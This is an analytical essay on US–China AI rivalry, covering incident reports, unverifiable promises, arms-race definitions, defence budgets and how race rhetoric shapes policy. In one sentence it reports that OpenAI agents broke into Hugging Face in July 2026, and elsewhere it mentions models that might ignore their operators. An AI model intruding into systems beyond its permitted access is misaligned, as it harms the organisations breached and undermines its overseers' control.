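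Shared tests address a different worry a government may have, that a rival's model is unsafe and will, for example, help a terrorist or ignore its operators. Shoker and colleagues point out that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so companies can publish safety tests without explaining how they made a model more capable. Two rivals could run the same test and exchange results. A good result would not show how powerful the rival's best model was, and the rival could have tested a safer version. It could publish a hash of the tested model, but this would help only if outsiders could later compare it with the model in use.

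Incident reports can keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. A quick message through the new channel would have offered them another explanation, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

In a made-up example, a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to have been an accident or an attack. Its rival reports an accident after 90% of real accidents, and also after 40% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. A report should lower the government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 31%, while the absence of a report should raise it to 86%. A channel for such reports therefore makes silence more alarming, even though the rival may be silent only because a company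 has not yet noticed what its model did, or has not told its government.

States can notify a rival of an activity before it happens. During the Cold War, states invited foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for war, and exchanged data on troop movements. China could announce in advance that it would fly several hundred uncrewed aircraft off its coast on a particular date, which would ease the fear that the flight was the start of an invasion. Rivals could also check such notices by satellite, since an unannounced exercise would stand out. Laboratory work can't be observed this way, so a state could leave its most important software out of every notice without anyone knowing.

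A hotline is for a crisis that has already begun. A leader can use it to ask whether a strange movement of drones was ordered or was a malfunction, but only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline may also be too slow to prevent fighting, because two groups of autonomous drones could start within seconds, long before an interpreter joined the call. It could then only help stop the fighting from spreading.

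A rival can learn about accidents and intentions from most of these measures, but few reveal how capable anyone's AI is. The fear of a secret lead would therefore remain. Keeping capabilities hidden may still be safer near the end of a close race, when disclosure raises the risk in some formal models.

### Is a promise worth making if nobody can check it?

A promise that cannot be verified may be worth little, because a government that means to cheat will promise too. Suppose the United States puts the chance that China will hold back in a race at 50%. A China that meant to hold back would certainly say so, and a China that meant to race would make the same promise 80% of the time. Hearing the promise should raise the estimate only to about 56%. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the United States should hold back if the chance is above 11%, so it would have held back without the promise.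 If being left behind were disastrous enough to raise the threshold to 93%, the promise would still leave the estimate far below it.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. Leaders do have some reason to keep public promises, since they lose credibility if they break them.

The biological weapons convention is a warning for such agreements because it had no inspections to expose the Soviet programme. A promise that cannot be checked can be worse than none if it persuades the honest side to stop looking for violations. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war "positive" but told Reuters that "we need action on disarmament diplomacy".

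Others think that weak promises are useful because they can become stronger ones. Shoker and colleagues argue that informal measures suit rivals who do not trust each other, since a government can try one without staking its full credibility on a treaty. Katzke and Futerman add that verification may matter most at the beginning, because trust can sustain itself once each side has seen the other comply for some time. A promise also gives officials grounds to refuse orders that would break it. An engineer asked to build a fully automatic launch system could point to the promise, and a leaked document about the system would be evidence that the government had broken it.

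Whether an agreement can work without inspections depends largely on whether a state would gain by breaking it. The United States had already given up biological weapons, so it lost little by keeping to the Biological Weapons Convention while the Soviet Union cheated. Most governments likewise have little to gain by giving up human control of nuclear launch. An American president has good reason to keep that decision with humans whatever China does. The 2024 statement therefore affirms something each side probably wants anyway, and it can reassure a rival a little even without inspections. The exception is a government that fears a first strike will kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

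A promise to keep humans in charge of attack drones has no such support. An army whose radio links fail in battle gains by letting software control its drones, and gains most if its enemy has kept the promise. The Shenzhen understanding, if it covers such drones at all, is therefore weakest on them, because they give armies the most reason to break it.

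## Arms race, adoption contest or neither: how the rivalry has been described

American officials often say that the United States is in an AI arms race with China, but many scholars reject the phrase. The wording matters because each description implies a different response from a rival to restraint. An official who expects China to race whatever happens has no reason to hold back, while one who thinks the race exists largely in American accounts may want to try restraint.

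A common test for an arms race is Wallace's definition, which sets a threshold of 10% annual growth in military spending. Scharre's 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, mentions two further conditions. The countries must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

### A race that must be won

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

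The fullest official statement of this view is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued it as a memo on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He ordered seven projects, including Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways to fight with and against AI, and Agent Network, which uses AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles. He also wanted the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

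Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to eliminate "blockers". A new board would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by law.

Hegseth did not name China or Russia in the memo. He referred only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and wrote that the United States was already ahead of them. He attributed the race to the pace of innovation in America's private sector. Classified annexes may describe Chinese or Russian systems, but in the public text he did not justify the hurry by claiming that a rival had a hidden capability.

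Others trace the race to politics. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States and China want different world orders, and that AI is a way to gain the power to shape one. If so, better information about each other's AI would not end the race, because their aims would still conflict. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them.

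China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially on chips. But when China's economic planning agency explained AI's importance in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, it compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, not to a weapon.

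### A contest to adopt a general technology

In 2021 Scharre also compared AI to electricity, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology whose largest effects on national power may come through the civilian economy. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. A country could therefore fall dangerously behind in AI without any rival building an AI weapon.

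He also pointed to spending, citing a Bloomberg Government finding that AI-related research and development made up about $5 billion of the American defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the contest was "clearly not an arms race" and put AI's share at about 1%, again citing Bloomberg's work from some years earlier. He said that such a small share meant AI was "not even a priority" for the Pentagon, whatever its leaders claimed, unlike the Joint Strike Fighter.

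Scharre sees the contest as one over how well armed forces use AI. He supposed that the leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But if the US military is five years behind those laboratories in adopting their work, which he considered a charitable estimate, he argued that a one-year lead means nothing. He told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology such as the tank or the aeroplane mattered more than having it first.

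Hegseth's strategy fits this description better than its language suggests. Many of his orders concern data sharing, hiring, contracts and getting existing models to the department's three million staff. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the seven projects as a way to force adoption across a large organisation without central political control. It suggests the United States could leapfrog China by learning faster and replacing what does not work.

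The comparison with electricity is weakest for cyber operations. A new aircraft takes years to reach a squadron, but an intelligence agency could use a model like Mythos soon after getting access to it, so a six-month lead might matter a lot. Scharre himself expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare. He also warned in 2021 of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions because it fears the other will react faster. That contest would not show up in budgets, because handing a decision to software may cost very little.

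### What the budgets show

Military spending in 2025 did not meet Wallace's test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), published these figures, with changes after inflation:

| Country | Military spending in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | +7.4% |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% |

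None of the three reached 10%, and American spending fell. China's spending grew faster than the 4 to 5% that Wallace considered normal. Russia's did too, but the war in Ukraine explains that better than competition over AI does. Russia also doesn't meet the condition of comparable capabilities, at least in AI, since its drones depend on American chips that it has to buy through resale markets.

For 2027, by contrast, the U.S. government asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence, 44% more than in 2026. That increase would be far above Wallace's threshold even after inflation. But $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills (DefenseScoop, 2026). Without that money, the increase would be about 9% before inflation. Even with it, the contest would meet the definition only if Chinese spending accelerated too.

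The request also weakens Scharre's claim that AI is not a priority. The $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics would be about 3.6% of the total. The sum is $40 billion more than the previous year's request for autonomous systems, an increase equal to about 4% of the entire 2026 defence budget. This category alone would add almost as much growth as Wallace thought normal for all military spending. Adding defences against drones brings the sum to more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov.

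However, this money was far from certain. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was in the base budget. The category covers drones and supply lines as well as software, so AI's share would be smaller than 3.6%.

Nobody has reliable year-by-year figures for spending on military AI alone. Bloomberg found $5 billion for 2020, about six times the $800 million that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2021, according to Transformer. The two figures probably count different things, so the difference between them is not good evidence that spending fell. The Pentagon's requests alone grew by about 31% a year after 2021, reaching $1.8 billion in 2024. Outsiders know even less about Chinese spending.

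Private investment is much larger than any of these sums. The $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 was almost 50 times the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems that year. Scharre reasonably left private money out of a test for an arms race because most of it does not buy weapons. But some of it increases military power, since the Pentagon's Maven system has run on a version of a commercial model.

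### Several races at once

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races. One is to use AI throughout the economy, and in that race American companies are strong in software but have fallen behind China in manufacturing.

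Chan told Congress, in testimony that Brookings published, that China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical machines amounts to several separate races. To make the most of their chips, Chinese developers design models that use only part of the network for each fragment of text, and they store the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. To win users, they release many of their models for anyone to download and adapt.

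Some of these efforts are succeeding. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total Hugging Face downloads, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In the podcast, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said that some American companies were uncomfortable using Chinese open models but did so because they cost 5% as much as American ones. The United States leads in other respects, including investment. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

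Chan summed up China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its latest five-year plan mentions general AI, but only as something to explore. This is the best-supported description of what Chinese companies are doing, but downloads and humanoid robots are evidence of commercial success, not of military intentions. The races also affect one another, since an industry that can make cheap robots in large numbers can probably make drones too.

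People who expect an intelligence explosion would object that the race to AGI matters more than all the others, because its winner could catch up everywhere else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replies that AGI would not be a finish line, since competitors could reproduce it, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. This is convincing if progress stays gradual, but four years would be a very long time if AI were greatly speeding up research.

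### A story that serves its tellers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined who had promoted the idea of a race in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of them set out much of the argument in the Transformer article. Technology companies, in this account, have used the race to win contracts and resist regulation:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
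- Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill on safety testing, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in an argument for looser copyright rules.

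AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage.

In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. He said his company could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that the claim of a hidden Chinese project was "just being used as a sales pitch". Convair had used a similar argument during the missile gap.

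Commercial interest does not explain everything. Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China and Nvidia for looser ones, so the race story alone cannot account for what the government chose. The article also reports that some of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger. Several research groups that influenced the Biden administration had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The article discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

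Edelman partly agreed with this account. He called the idea of a race, as used in American politics, a "rationalization of policy", something officials invoke after deciding what they want. But he thought officials in both countries used the idea this way, and that it was "more baked into the dynamic in China". If he is right, American companies could have exaggerated the race without inventing it.

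### How far ahead is the United States?

In the podcast's opening clips, President Trump says the United States is leading China "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". Chan estimated the gap at several months or more. Asia Society put it at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. Edelman said it could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you asked.

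One way to measure the gap is by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's test score. The answer depends on the test, and outsiders can include only models they can use. Suppose an American company withholds its best model for six months, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one three months after the American release. The public gap is three months, but the American company was nine months ahead.

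Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, partly for this reason. Better measurement might not settle the argument about racing, because someone who already favours a race can treat a small lead as a reason to hurry and a large one as an advantage to defend.

### What each description predicts about restraint

If the United States slowed part of its AI work, the four descriptions would lead it to expect different responses from China.

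| Description | What China would do | Evidence that would count against the description |
|---|---|---|
| A race that must be won | Use the pause to catch up or overtake | China also slows down, although it could have gained by continuing |
| A contest of adoption | Keep adopting AI, but perhaps accept limits on some uses | A slightly better model gives one side a decisive military advantage |
| Several races | Hold back where it is not trying to lead and press on elsewhere | China moves most of its resources into AGI |
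| A promoted story | Continue with its economic plans and feel less need to race | A secret Chinese crash programme comes to light |

The United States has not held back on a large scale, so nobody has seen how China would respond, and the available evidence is indirect. Transformer notes that China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that China is already racing to AGI as fast as it can. But China gives up little by holding back if its companies lack the chips to compete, and American officials can't infer anything from this restraint about Chinese drones.

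Scharre's description suggests that a pause in developing the best models would do the US military little harm in the short term, because the military has not yet absorbed the models it already has. But Scharre thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic, because armed forces have too much to gain from them.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the race with China is not worth running. If both governments came to believe this, they would be in something like the trust dilemma, and reassurance could help. If, as NIPP holds, the rivals want incompatible world orders, their situation would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance would achieve nothing.

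### Can talk of a race cause one?

The chip industry provides the best evidence that American fears of competition with China created that competition. China had been building a chip industry since the 1990s and set ambitious targets in 2014. Chan told Congress that two sets of American restrictions then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer, and the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had nearly 41% in 2025. Some of that change would have happened without a national effort, because the controls also kept Nvidia's best products out of China.

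Edelman asked whether the United States had created "a self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening economic nationalists in Beijing, and admitted that "we may never know". But Chinese planners who had lost a supplier to export controls would have looked for another, whatever Americans called the contest.

There is less evidence about the effect of talk alone. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, though that is only one person's remark. Americans have talked about a race for nine years, but this has not led to any known Chinese crash programme for AGI. Khrushchev's boasts in 1959 had more effect, perhaps because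 he claimed to be mass-producing a particular weapon.

A foreign government should be less alarmed by American talk of an AI race if it thinks officials talk that way to get laws through Congress than if it takes them literally. Sacks said that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In a made-up example, Chinese officials see a 50% chance that the United States would race even if China held back. They would expect race talk 90% of the time from a government that meant to race. If a more restrained government would talk the same way 60% of the time, to get laws passed, hearing such talk should raise their estimate only to 60%. If a restrained government would do so only 10% of the time, their estimate should rise to 90%.

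Expecting a threat can also distort the evidence for it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that KGB officers had an incentive to send reports, so they supplied bogus data. Intelligence agencies that reward analysts for finding signs of a rival's AI programme could mislead themselves in the same way.

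Talk of an AI race may most directly affect the country that uses it. In 2021 Scharre warned that belief in a race could lead armed forces to use AI before they had tested it properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a budget deadline, with no rival involved, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. In 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat slowness as the greater risk. His memo does not show that anyone has skipped a particular test, but Chinese commanders can read it too and may shorten their own testing in response.
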